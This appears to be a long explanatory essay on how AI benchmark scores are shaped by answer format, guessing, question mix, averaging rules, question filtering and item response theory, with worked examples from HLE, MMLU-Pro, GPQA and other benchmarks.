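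The low figure for multiple choice means that a model's result on the multiple-choice version of a problem is a poor guide to whether it can solve the problem without seeing the options, not that the letters are marked badly. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but couldn't produce the answer. The fourth method gave the model about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but often counted different questions as correct, which the totals don't show.

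No program can check the answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so two of the researchers marked responses from four models by hand, 800 on the first and 792 on the second. Recent language models given the reference answer agreed with the human markers about as closely as the humans agreed with each other. Multiple choice and judges without a reference answer agreed with the humans much less, and over 80% of the errors by the strongest of those judges came from accepting wrong answers.

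Scores also fell when the answer options were removed. On GPQA Diamond they dropped by more than 20 points across 17 models, and the best model scored about 60%. The models' ranking changed too, in some cases by a statistically significant amount. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 fell considerably in the ranking, while smaller commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Using a different language model as the matcher did not significantly change the ranking.

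These results cover only questions that make sense without their options. "Which of the following is true?" can't be answered without them, and many other questions would have several correct answers. On GPQA Diamond, the human markers accepted 126 of the 198 questions. On MMLU-Pro, an automatic filter cut about 12,000 questions to 5,500, and the markers then accepted 493 of a sample of 800. The selection removed many law, history and psychology questions, so the remaining test has a larger share of science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could get the matcher to accept vague answers or lists of several possibilities.

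### The same questions in both formats

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a large comparison of the two formats in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They asked six chatbots with web search about stories that the BBC had just published in six languages. The main study used five-option questions. For one day's questions they also asked for free answers, which gave them 850 pairs in which one chatbot answered the same question in both formats. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models marked the answers.

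The paper gives the gap as "16–17%", but these are percentage points, equal to 18% to 19% of the correct multiple-choice answers. The gap ranged from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, although Gemini's figure comes from 100 questions rather than 150 because some of its data was missing. All three graders ranked the six chatbots in the same order as the multiple-choice scores.

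Random guessing explains only part of the gap. If the chatbots knew 71% of the answers and guessed the rest from five options, they would score about 77%, ten points below their actual result. Correcting the multiple-choice score for chance gives 84%, still far above the free-answer score. The remaining difference probably has several causes. A likely one is that the options let a chatbot get from an estimate to the exact answer. When the main study asked for the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, GPT-5 worked out about 6,050 per 100,000 people from other figures, then chose the closest option, 6,240, which was correct. Without the options, it might well have given the wrong number.

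Comparisons in other fields also find higher scores when models are given answer options, but not on every question. In *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), which tests spatial understanding of video, GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% on 200 questions with options and 45.0% without. Yet on 37% of the questions it got wrong with options, its answer without them was at least partly right. In *LongAudioSpan*, a model was right only in multiple choice in 19% of cases and only in its free-form answer in 6%. The outcome was the same in both formats in another 36%, and in the remaining 39% the free-form answer earned partial credit.

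When researchers turn multiple-choice questions into open ones, they often use the text of the correct option as the reference answer. A model that gives the right answer in other words may then lose credit, which can exaggerate the difference in scores between the two formats. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which compares formats for questions about video, acknowledges that this inflates the gap it reports by an unknown amount.

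### Questions with several right answers

A multi-select question has more than one right option, and testers usually give credit only for the complete set. If the question specifies that r of its m options are right, a random guess succeeds with probability 1/C(m, r), where C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r options from m. For two right options out of four, there are six possible pairs, so the chance level is 1/6, or about 17%. If the question doesn't specify how many are right, there are 15 ways to select at least one of the four options, and the chance level falls to about 7%.

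Under all-or-nothing marking, a single wrong choice also loses all credit for the question. A model that judges each of four options correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole set right only 81% of the time. One of the Scrum questions asks for the best two of four answers about when to refine a team's list of work. The models consistently chose one right option and one wrong, and received no credit.

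Vilar and colleagues tested three models, each with three prompts, on 96 Scrum questions split equally among single-answer, multi-select and true-or-false. Average accuracy was 94.5% on single-answer questions, 88.2% on multi-select and 87.5% on true-or-false. If every single-answer and multi-select question had four options, and every multi-select question had two right answers, correcting for chance would lower these figures to about 93%, 86% and 75%. Accuracy on true-or-false questions would then be clearly the lowest, although the raw score is close to the one for multi-select.

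But each format had its own questions, so this isn't a paired comparison like the news study. The true-or-false questions may have covered harder points, and with 32 questions per format, each question counts for about three percentage points. The chance correction is also doubtful here, because a model misled by plausible false statements isn't guessing at random.

### The case for multiple choice

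Multiple choice has lasted because answers are easy to mark and, once the key is settled, there is no dispute about which are correct. It can also test subjects in which few questions have a single short answer. Its supporters can accept that it inflates scores and still argue that it ranks models correctly, which is what most people use a benchmark for.

Cost is a weaker argument for multiple choice than it used to be. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more, even with a large model as the matcher. Models wrote longer responses when they had options, often because they solved the problem first and then went back through the list when their answer wasn't on it. Multiple choice still has the advantage of objectivity. In the news study, the three graders were unanimous on 94.7% of the free answers and disagreed on the rest.

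The six news chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, but Chandak and colleagues' 17 models did not. A longer list has more models with close scores that can swap places, and some models seem to gain much more from answer options than others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes similarly mixed findings in earlier work on safety tests, where one project found a large gap between the formats and another found that results in the two formats were correlated. These findings are compatible because scores can fall a long way while the models stay in roughly the same order.

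Multiple choice is least reliable for comparing two versions of the same model. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examines pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. On average, pruned models lost 21% of the accuracy they could lose on free-answer questions but only 5% on multiple choice. Making the wrong options more similar to the right answer hardly changed the result. A developer who tested a pruned model only with multiple choice would miss most of the loss.

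A change in procedure could reduce the distortion while keeping marking easy. Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-answer performance if models did all their reasoning before they saw the options and then only picked a letter. This is difficult with models that always reason before responding, because they can reason again once the options appear.

### What guessing could add on HLE

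In Phan and colleagues' HLE, 24% of the 2,500 questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. Random guessing on those 600 questions would get at most 120 right on average, or 4.8% of the full benchmark.

That was a large share of the early scores. Four of the eight models in the original results scored below 4.8%, from GPT-4o at 2.7% to Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6%. A model can do worse than guessing because the organisers kept multiple-choice questions only if leading models had, on average, done worse than chance on them. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%. If it knew the same share of answers in both formats and guessed the rest from five options, it knew 3.4% of the answers and gained the other 4.6 points by guessing.

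Guessing matters much less at higher scores. The top score on Scale Labs' HLE leaderboard is 54.8%. By the same calculation, 52.5 points of that come from known answers and 2.3 from guessing. Phan and colleagues warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. In principle, a model could rise from 3% to 7% without learning any new answers if it stopped choosing tempting wrong options and picked at random instead.

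## How the mix of questions and the averaging rule set the total

Guessing adds points only to the multiple-choice part of a mixed test, so its effect on the total depends on how large that part is. More generally, a model's accuracy on any group of questions counts in proportion to that group's share of the test, which the test's designers decide.

### The total as a weighted sum

Divide the n questions of a test into groups that don't overlap, such as formats or subjects. Suppose group g has n_g questions and the model gets c_g of them right. Its accuracy on the group is a_g = c_g/n_g, and the group's share of the test is w_g = n_g/n. Adding up the correct answers from all groups gives

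A = (1/n) Σ c_g = Σ (n_g/n)(c_g/n_g) = Σ w_g a_g

The shares add up to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the group accuracies. It can't be higher than the best of them or lower than the worst.

In the 100-question test from the first section, model A's total is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. Model B's total is also 70%, because it scored 70% on both formats. The next table uses the same accuracies and changes only the mix of formats.

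| Multiple choice / short answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 | 80% | 70% |
| 60 / 40 | 70% | 70% |
| 20 / 80 | 50% | 70% |

Replacing a short-answer question with a multiple-choice one raises A's expected score by half a point and doesn't change B's. The models tie only when 60 of the questions are multiple choice, so the test's author could put either model ahead by changing the mix, without making any question easier or harder.

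Errors add up the same way, 1 − A = Σ w_g (1 − a_g), so a model can have a high total and still be weak in one area. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models scored between 96% and 98%, but 73% of the wrong answers in the study were on visual perception. If a quarter of a test is about visual perception, and a model scores 97% overall with 73% of its errors in that quarter, its accuracy is about 91% on visual perception and 99% on everything else.

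### Averaging over questions or over groups

In the formula above, every question has the same weight. A tester can instead average the groups' accuracies, which makes each w_g equal to 1/k for k groups, however many questions each group contains. Machine-learning researchers call the first rule a micro-average and the second a macro-average.

Averaging over questions and averaging over subjects can give very different scores. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly in a subject with 100 questions, and 90% in a subject with 1,500. Averaging over questions gives (60 + 1,350)/1,600 = 88.1%, while averaging over subjects gives (60 + 90)/2 = 75%. MMLU has around 1,500 test questions on professional law and only 100 on college mathematics, so an MMLU score is ambiguous unless the tester specifies the averaging rule.

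Averaging over questions makes sense if the mix is deliberate or resembles what users will ask. If one subject is large only because its questions were easy to collect, averaging over subjects stops it from dominating the total. But that rule also gives small subjects a lot of influence. In the example, one more correct answer in the small subject raises the average by half a point, 15 times as much as one in the large subject.

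Giving every subject equal weight also makes the score depend on how questions are grouped into subjects. Yeadon and colleagues counted 182 HLE questions in the physics category, but 228 when they included narrower fields such as biophysics and atmospheric physics. If biophysics became its own subject, its few questions would count as much as all of mathematics. The change would hardly matter if every question had equal weight, because the biophysics questions would keep their small share of the total.

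Artificial Analysis similarly weights whole benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each make up 25% of the index. HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions contribute 10%, and so do the 40 problems the index uses from CritPt, a physics benchmark, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. These weights reflect the firm's opinion about what matters, and a reader who disagrees could weight the same results differently and get a different ranking.

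### When the better model gets the lower total

If two models answer different mixes of questions, one can be more accurate on every group of questions and still have the lower total. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Suppose models E and F answer questions in the same two formats but in different proportions.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on multiple choice | 80% | 75% |
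| Accuracy on short answer | 40% | 35% |
| Multiple-choice questions in its test | 20 | 80 |
| Short-answer questions in its test | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 48% | 67% |

E is five points better on each format but finishes 19 points behind, because most of its questions are in the format that both models find harder. Write e_g and f_g for the two models' accuracies on group g, and u_g and v_g for the group's share of E's test and of F's. The gap between the totals then splits into two parts:

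Σ u_g e_g − Σ v_g f_g = Σ u_g (e_g − f_g) + Σ (u_g − v_g) f_g

The first part comes from the difference in accuracy and adds 5 points for E. The second comes from the difference in mix and subtracts 24.

This reversal can't happen when both models answer the same questions. Each group then has the same share, w_g, for both models, so the second part is zero and the gap is

Σ w_g (e_g − f_g)

If model E is more accurate than model F on every group of questions, E's total must be higher on any mix they share. The gap between their totals is the sum of E's lead on each group multiplied by that group's share of the questions. No share is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive. Because E leads by five points on every group, it leads by exactly five points in total, whatever the mix. The same reasoning holds when a tester averages over groups, as long as the tester uses the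 same rule for both models.

The proof doesn't cover cases in which each model leads on some groups of questions. Models A and B answered the same 100 questions, but which one scores higher overall still depends on the mix of questions.

The mix of questions can differ between models when testers give some of them only part of a benchmark, for example because a model can't process images. A tester who wants a smaller test can preserve the mix by sampling the same fraction of each group. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes software for running many benchmarks in one framework, uses a 249-question subset of HLE that has 10% of the questions from each category. In a simple random sample of that size, the share of mathematics questions would typically differ from the share in the full benchmark by about three percentage points.

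### Subjects on HLE

Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE's questions and engineering only 4%. This imbalance is partly deliberate, because the organisers wanted to emphasise mathematics problems that test deep reasoning. The next table lists the subject shares beside results that Phan and colleagues published in early 2025 for two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models score far higher, but the effect of the mix on a total is easy to see in these older results.

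| Subject | Share of HLE | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 18.6% | 9.1% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Physics | 9% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Chemistry | 7% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Engineering | 4% | 6.5% | 14.5% |
| Other | 9% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| Average over questions | | 13.4% | 8.5% |
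| Average over subjects | | 10.0% | 8.5% |

o3-mini's total of 13.4% is higher than its accuracy in six of the eight subjects. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is 4.9 points if every question counts equally, but only about 1.5 if every subject does. Mathematics accounts for most of the difference, since a 9.5-point lead on 41% of the questions is worth 3.9 points by itself. DeepSeek-R1 was ahead in the humanities, engineering and the "other" category.

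The table shows each subject's share of the whole benchmark, but both models answered only the questions without images. Applying those shares to o3-mini's accuracies gives 12.9% rather than 13.4%, because mathematics makes up an even larger share of the text-only questions.

The averaging rule changes the order of two other models. On the text-only questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.3%, but averaging their accuracies over the eight subjects puts Claude ahead, 5.1% to 4.1%. Most of that lead comes from engineering, where Claude scored 9.7% and Gemini 3.2%. Those percentages fit a group of 62 questions, of which Claude got six right and Gemini two. A difference of four answers out of more than 2,000 accounts for most of the one-point lead, so the ranking by subject average is no more trustworthy than the ranking by overall score.

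A change in procedure can also affect the total more when it improves accuracy in a subject with many questions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, reports that a new prompt raised the model's HLE accuracy by 6 to 7 points. The gain was mainly in mathematics, because the prompt used the same answer format as the model's mathematical training examples. If the whole gain came from mathematics, the model's accuracy in that subject must have risen by roughly 15 points. The same improvement in engineering would have added less than one point to the total.

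A breakdown by subject therefore helps explain a total, but it may not reveal separate abilities. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) found that subject labels explain little of the variation in models' results on the questions it studied.

HLE-Diamond has equal numbers of reasoning and knowledge questions, so averaging over questions and averaging over the two halves give the same total:

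A = (a_reasoning + a_knowledge)/2

An even split stops either half from dominating the total, but the total doesn't show how a model did on each half. The Intelligence Index uses only the combined figure, so two models with opposite strengths could get the same credit toward their index scores.

### Measuring how even a model's accuracy is

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony for how evenly a model performs across the parts of a benchmark. It ranges from 0 to 1. They calculate it separately for each model and benchmark:

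1. A program sorts the questions into between 2 and 20 groups. It puts two questions together if the model spreads its probability over possible words in a similar way when answering them.
2. For each of the k groups, the program computes the share wᵢ and the accuracy aᵢ. It also computes the weighted average μ = Σ wᵢaᵢ, which is the ordinary accuracy score.
3. Each group gets a closeness value, Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²). This is 1 if the group's accuracy equals the total and approaches 0 as the two move apart. The number b sets how quickly it falls.
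4. The program multiplies each closeness value by the group's share and rescales the results to add up to 1, so that pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ.
5. Harmony is the entropy of these values, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is spread, divided by its maximum: H = −(1/log k) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Harmony is high when the groups are similar in size and the model's accuracy on each is close to its total score. If the groups are the two formats of the 100-question test, model A has a Harmony of 0.90 and model B has 0.97. Model B is equally accurate on both formats, but its Harmony is below 1 because the groups differ in size, with 60 questions in one and 40 in the other.

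The Harmony values for A and B are surprisingly close, given that A's accuracy differs by 50 points between the formats. This is because Uzunoğlu and colleagues set b from the spread of the group accuracies, with a minimum of 0.02, so a wider spread also makes the measure less sensitive to differences. If A had scored 72% and 67% on the two formats instead of 90% and 40%, its total would still be 70% and its Harmony would still be 0.90. Harmony can therefore hide the size of a gap that the group accuracies would show.

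Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. To test whether uneven benchmarks distort scores, they removed questions that were very similar to others and measured accuracy again. Scores stayed stable on benchmarks with high Harmony but often changed by a statistically significant amount on those with low Harmony. This supports their argument, but the comparison favours it somewhat. They removed as little as 5% of the questions from the most harmonious benchmarks and up to half from the least harmonious, so scores on the least harmonious could change more.

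They also followed two small OLMo 2 models through training. After an early dip, Harmony rose steadily while total accuracy increased only slightly. The models' accuracy was becoming more even across the groups, which the total alone would not have shown.

Their main example of an unbalanced benchmark is ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC school science questions. They describe it as overwhelmed by questions on biological concepts, at the expense of subjects such as geography, physics and chemistry. But their own breakdown for the Qwen3 family of models puts only 24.1% of the questions in biology, fewer than the 32.6% on general scientific principles. The mix also has almost no effect on the score of Qwen3-14B, the largest of these models. Its accuracy ranges from 79.9% to 87.2% across seven groups, but the average is 84.2% whether each question or each group counts equally. Harmony groups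 questions differently for each model, so biology may have a larger share for other models, but this breakdown doesn't show a distorted total.

The college physics part of MMLU is a better example of uneven performance. Qwen3-14B scored 69.6% there and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 58.8%, yet the smaller model did better on special relativity, by 71.4% to 57.1%, and on electromagnetism, by 83.3% to 66.7%. Those leads amount to two questions and one question, because only 14 of the test's 102 questions cover special relativity and only six cover electromagnetism.

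## How question difficulty shapes the score

An accuracy score weights every question equally, but some questions distinguish between models much better than others. Questions that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, don't distinguish between them at all.

### Questions that don't separate models

Suppose a tester gives the 100-question test to many models, and every model gets the same 50 questions right and the same 10 wrong. The 50 easy questions add 50 points to every score, so the models' scores can differ only on the remaining 40. Models A and B, which both scored 70%, each got 20 of those 40 right. A third model, G, scored 74% and got 24 right.

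If the tester drops the 60 questions that don't separate the models, A and B fall to 50% and G falls to 60%. G's lead grows from 4 percentage points to 10, but it is still four questions.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They set aside 1,685 questions (8%) because every text-generating model gave the same answer, usually the correct one. Such questions don't distinguish between those models, but they still show what models can do, and one that no model can answer today may separate stronger models later.

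As models improve, there are more questions that every model gets right. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum. Their ranking then depends on the few questions that only some of them get right, and the answer key may be wrong for some of those.

### An easy half and a hard half

In *TABVERSE*, Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built a test of 700 questions about tables, half easy and half hard. They had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each answer every question from three differently formatted images of the same table. They labeled a question easy if at least four of the six answers were correct, and hard otherwise. Both halves have the same mix of tasks, with 50 questions of each of seven kinds, such as looking up one value or counting entries.

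The strongest models that can read images often scored above 80% or 90% on the easy half but below 40% on the hard half. Scores of 90% on the easy half and 40% on the hard half give a total of 65%, about what Gemini 3 Flash scored. If four fifths of the questions had been easy, the same two scores would have given a total of 80%.

The labeling itself creates part of this gap for the two models that supplied the labels. Apart from differences between runs, their average accuracy on those images can't be above 50% on the hard questions or below 67% on the easy ones. The other models' accuracy also fell on the hard half, which is better evidence that the labels capture real difficulty.

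### Choosing questions because models fail them

HLE's organisers tested each question on several leading models before human review. They kept a question only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse than random guessing. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, which left about 13,000 questions for human review. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the question's writer to change the question, for example by altering the number of options.

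This kind of filter lowers the scores of the models used in it. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 candidate questions. It always gets 400 right, always gets 300 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 300, so its accuracy is 55%. The filter runs the model once on each question and keeps the ones it gets wrong, which are the 300 it can't answer and, on average, 150 of the uncertain ones. On this 450-question test, the model gets about half of those 150 right and scores 17%.

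A second model might also answer 55% of the candidate questions correctly but not be used in the filter. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, it would still score about 55% on the finished test. In practice, models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the second model would probably score between 17% and 55%. It would look better than the first model only because the filter was based on the first model's mistakes.

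Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low early scores on HLE were "partially by design". Models still scored above zero because a model can fail a question during filtering and get it right later. The organisers chose to keep such questions rather than filter more aggressively.

The filter is another reason for their caution about small gains near zero, since a new model could gain a few points just by having different weak spots from the models in the filter. Luck on the 150 uncertain questions in the example would also typically move the first model's score by more than a point from one run to the next.

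### The logistic curve

Exam designers account for question difficulty with a statistical method called item response theory ("item" means question). They use many test takers' results on each question to estimate an ability, θ (theta), for each test taker and one or more numbers that describe each question. Researchers usually set the scale so that the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.

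The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty. This is a logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in the shape of an S. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If b is 1, a model with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance and one with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance.

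The two-parameter model adds the question's discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a is 2, those chances become 12% and 88%, so the question distinguishes the two models better. If a is 0, the curve is flat and both models have the same chance of answering correctly.

The three-parameter model adds a guessing floor, c, for questions that a weak model can get right by luck:

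P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This is the know-or-guess formula with the logistic curve in place of κ. The table gives the probabilities for a question of difficulty 1.

| | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, c = 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| a = 2, c = 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| a = 2, c = 0.25 | 34% | 63% | 91% |

The curve also shows why the same gain in accuracy can require different gains in ability. On a test where every question has a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, models with abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 would score 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Each one-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, but the gains in accuracy shrink from 23 points to 3. Going from 95% to 98% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 73%.

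Real tests have questions of many difficulties, and an improving model's score rises fastest where many questions are near its level. If a test had only very easy and very hard questions, a model could improve a lot with almost no change in its score.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, found this compression in the results of more than 3,000 models on public benchmarks. Among the weakest models, those with accuracies between 10% and 15% ranged in ability from about −3 to −1. The ability scale is partly a convention, though, because its units depend on the curve chosen.

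### When the number correct is enough

It may seem that a model should get more credit for answering hard questions correctly. In the Rasch model, it doesn't. The estimated ability is the value of θ that makes the model's actual marks most probable. If xᵢ is the mark on question i and bᵢ its difficulty, the probability of the whole set of marks is

L(θ) = e^(θ Σ xᵢ) × e^(−Σ xᵢbᵢ) / Π (1 + e^(θ − bᵢ))

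where Π means that the terms for all the questions are multiplied together. The marks and θ appear together only in the first factor, through Σ xᵢ, which is the number of correct answers. The second factor depends on which questions the model got right, but it doesn't contain θ, so it can't change the estimate. Two models that answer the same questions and get the same number right therefore have the same estimated ability.

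Suppose a test has one easy question (b = −1) and one hard one (b = 1). One model gets only the easy question right, and another gets only the hard one right. The second result is about seven times less probable at any level of ability, but both models get an ability estimate of 0. Success on the hard question is evidence of high ability, but failure on the easy one is evidence of low ability, and the two cancel out exactly in this statistical model.

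The two-parameter model replaces Σ xᵢ with Σ aᵢxᵢ, so each correct answer counts in proportion to the question's discrimination. On the 100-question test, suppose the short-answer questions have a discrimination of 1 and the multiple-choice questions 0.5. Model A's weighted sum is 0.5 × 54 + 16 = 43, and model B's is 0.5 × 42 + 28 = 49. B then has the higher ability, although both models scored 70%. If the discriminations were swapped, A would lead 62 to 56.

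Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show the effect of this weighting on MMLU's high school government and politics questions. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option, rather than marking it right or wrong. When they plotted ability against the plain average of these probabilities, the models formed several curved bands, one of them made up mostly of models derived from Mistral's. When they weighted the average by discrimination, the bands nearly merged into one curve. They point out that the merging follows from how the method estimates ability and isn't evidence that the model families are alike.

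### Two models at 83.3%

Li and colleagues give an example of two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a two-option test of common-sense reasoning, but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. On a question with a difficulty of 0.9, a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, the first model would have a 57% chance of answering correctly and the second a 43% chance.

The first model did better on the harder questions and the second on the easier ones. Li and colleagues attribute the gap in the models' estimated abilities partly to this difference, since correct answers to difficult questions are strong evidence of high ability, while correct answers to easy ones are expected. But difficulty alone can't produce the gap, because in the Rasch model, where questions differ only in difficulty, the two estimates would be equal.

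Li and colleagues used the three-parameter model, in which difficulty alone would favour the second model. A correct answer there has a weight of

a(P − c) / (P(1 − c))

With a discrimination of 1 and a guessing floor of 0.5, a correct answer has a weight of 0.95 if the model had a 95% chance of getting the question right, but only 0.33 if its chance was 60%. A correct answer to a hard question counts for less because it is more likely to be a lucky guess.

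The first model must therefore be ahead because of discrimination, and Li and colleagues also say that the harder questions in this example were more discriminating. The gap of 0.6 means the first model did well on the questions that best separated the other models. Whether it is also better at common-sense reasoning depends on why those questions separated them.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

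Item response theory can also make a test shorter. In the two-parameter model, the information a question provides about a model's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P)

A question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of answering it correctly. For a question with a discrimination of 2, the information is 1 when ability equals difficulty but only 0.07 when they are two units apart. After each answer, an adaptive test updates its estimate of the model's ability and asks the question that would provide the most information at that estimate. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

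Li and colleagues' version stops once the ability estimate is precise enough. Their question set for HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, has 5,600 questions, and the test used 41 of them on average. The resulting ability estimates differed from those based on the full set by an average of 0.16.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested whether this approach improves measurement as well as saving time. They used the results of 102 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks. They then followed six other models through training, using 61 to 94 saved versions of each. The table compares three methods, each using 50 questions per benchmark.

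| | Random questions, accuracy | Random questions, ability | Adaptive questions, ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between a model's ranks on related benchmarks (lower is better) | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluctuation between successive versions (lower is better) | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Correlation between score and training progress (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Replacing accuracy with ability mainly made results on one benchmark better at predicting results on another. Adaptive selection did more to reduce the fluctuations. With 500 questions, the gap between ranks was almost the same for all three methods, at 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, but the adaptive method fluctuated less than half as much as the others.

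These results answer a 2024 criticism by Lovish Madaan and colleagues, who wrote of a "false promise of item response theory" because using it made scores fluctuate more. Hofmann and colleagues found the same problem in two earlier methods that give every model the same short list of questions, but not in adaptive testing.

Ability scores can also keep rising after accuracy has levelled off. In the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 HellaSwag questions showed no clear improvement, while its estimated ability rose steadily. The method can't remove the limit altogether, because all questions that none of the 102 models could answer get the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would soon reach those questions, and their difficulty estimates wouldn't show which were harder. The estimates therefore need regular updates with results from newer models.

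The curves can also reveal bad questions. A stronger model is normally more likely to match the answer key, but it may be less likely to when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel therefore looked for questions whose results fitted a falling curve better than a rising one. Of the 200 they flagged most strongly, 95% had a wrong key, although a language model rather than human experts made most of those judgements. On tests of preferred answers, one reward model (a model that rates answers) matched 78% of the suspected wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to those tests.

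### How far the two rankings differ

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) compared ability rankings with accuracy rankings on seven sets of questions. One had results from 140 models and the other six from 2,211. The rankings agreed less on the sets where discrimination varied more from question to question. The two-parameter formula predicts this, because the rankings would be identical if every question had the same discrimination. The result therefore shows when the choice of method matters, but not which ranking is better.

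Difficulty estimates for one set of mathematics problems mostly rose with the levels that people had assigned, with exceptions that included the easiest level in geometry. Problems that are hard for people therefore aren't always hard for models.

In Li and colleagues' data, the correlation between ability and accuracy was 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Even so, 23% of models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag moved by more than ten places when ranked by ability instead of accuracy. Ten places is a small shift in a list of more than 3,000 models, about a third of one percent of its length.

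Pairs of related tests provide better evidence for ability scores. When Li and colleagues ranked models by ability instead of accuracy, the correlation between the rankings on MMLU's college and high school chemistry questions rose from 0.44 to 0.90. For GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions, it rose from 0.50 to 0.74.

The weights can also remove questions that a user cares about. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, 121 of MMLU's 270 high school mathematics questions had a discrimination of zero, so they had no effect on estimated ability. That result depends partly on which models were in the sample, because a question that doesn't separate models that are weak at mathematics may separate stronger ones.

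### Too few models and more than one ability

Exam boards can estimate difficulty from thousands of students' answers, but there are far fewer independently developed language models. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its results but doesn't add another test taker. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the estimates for each question shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many.

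Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are modified copies of one another. Land and Bikel left out models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was too similar to another's, leaving 114. Li and colleagues tested how much this similarity mattered on ARC, a set of school science questions. They estimated the question parameters from 3,296 models, leaving out all 321 in the Mixtral family, and then tested the Mixtral models. The estimates carried over fairly well to the new family but less well to newer models. At the strictest setting, the average error in ability was 0.091 for the Mixtral models, compared with 0.084 when the test models were a random sample. For models released after those used in the estimates, it was 0.126.

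A more basic objection is that one number may not be enough to describe a model. In all three versions of the curve, a model with more ability is at least as likely as a weaker one to answer any given question correctly. But model A is 20 points ahead of model B on multiple choice and 30 points behind on short answers. A single ability can't explain both gaps, and gaps this large are unlikely to be luck.

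Real models show similar patterns. Land and Bikel found that reward models did better on tests of preferred answers, and worse on factual ones, than their overall ability would suggest. Qu and colleagues list assuming a single ability as a limitation of their work, particularly for broad benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro.

A more complex statistical model isn't necessarily better. Hofmann and colleagues tried giving each language model several abilities, and also tried using one ability for all six benchmarks. Both worked less well than a separate single ability for each benchmark. This suggests that one ability can usefully summarize performance on a fairly narrow test, even if it doesn't fully describe the language model.

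### Equal accuracy, different answers

Neither accuracy nor ability shows which questions a model gets right. In *Benchmark Illusion* (not the similarly titled paper on pruning), Yang and Wang (2026) measured how often pairs of models gave different answers to the same question. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers on 16% to 66% of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions and 17% to 65% of GPQA's 448. Among models above 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38% on MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% on GPQA.

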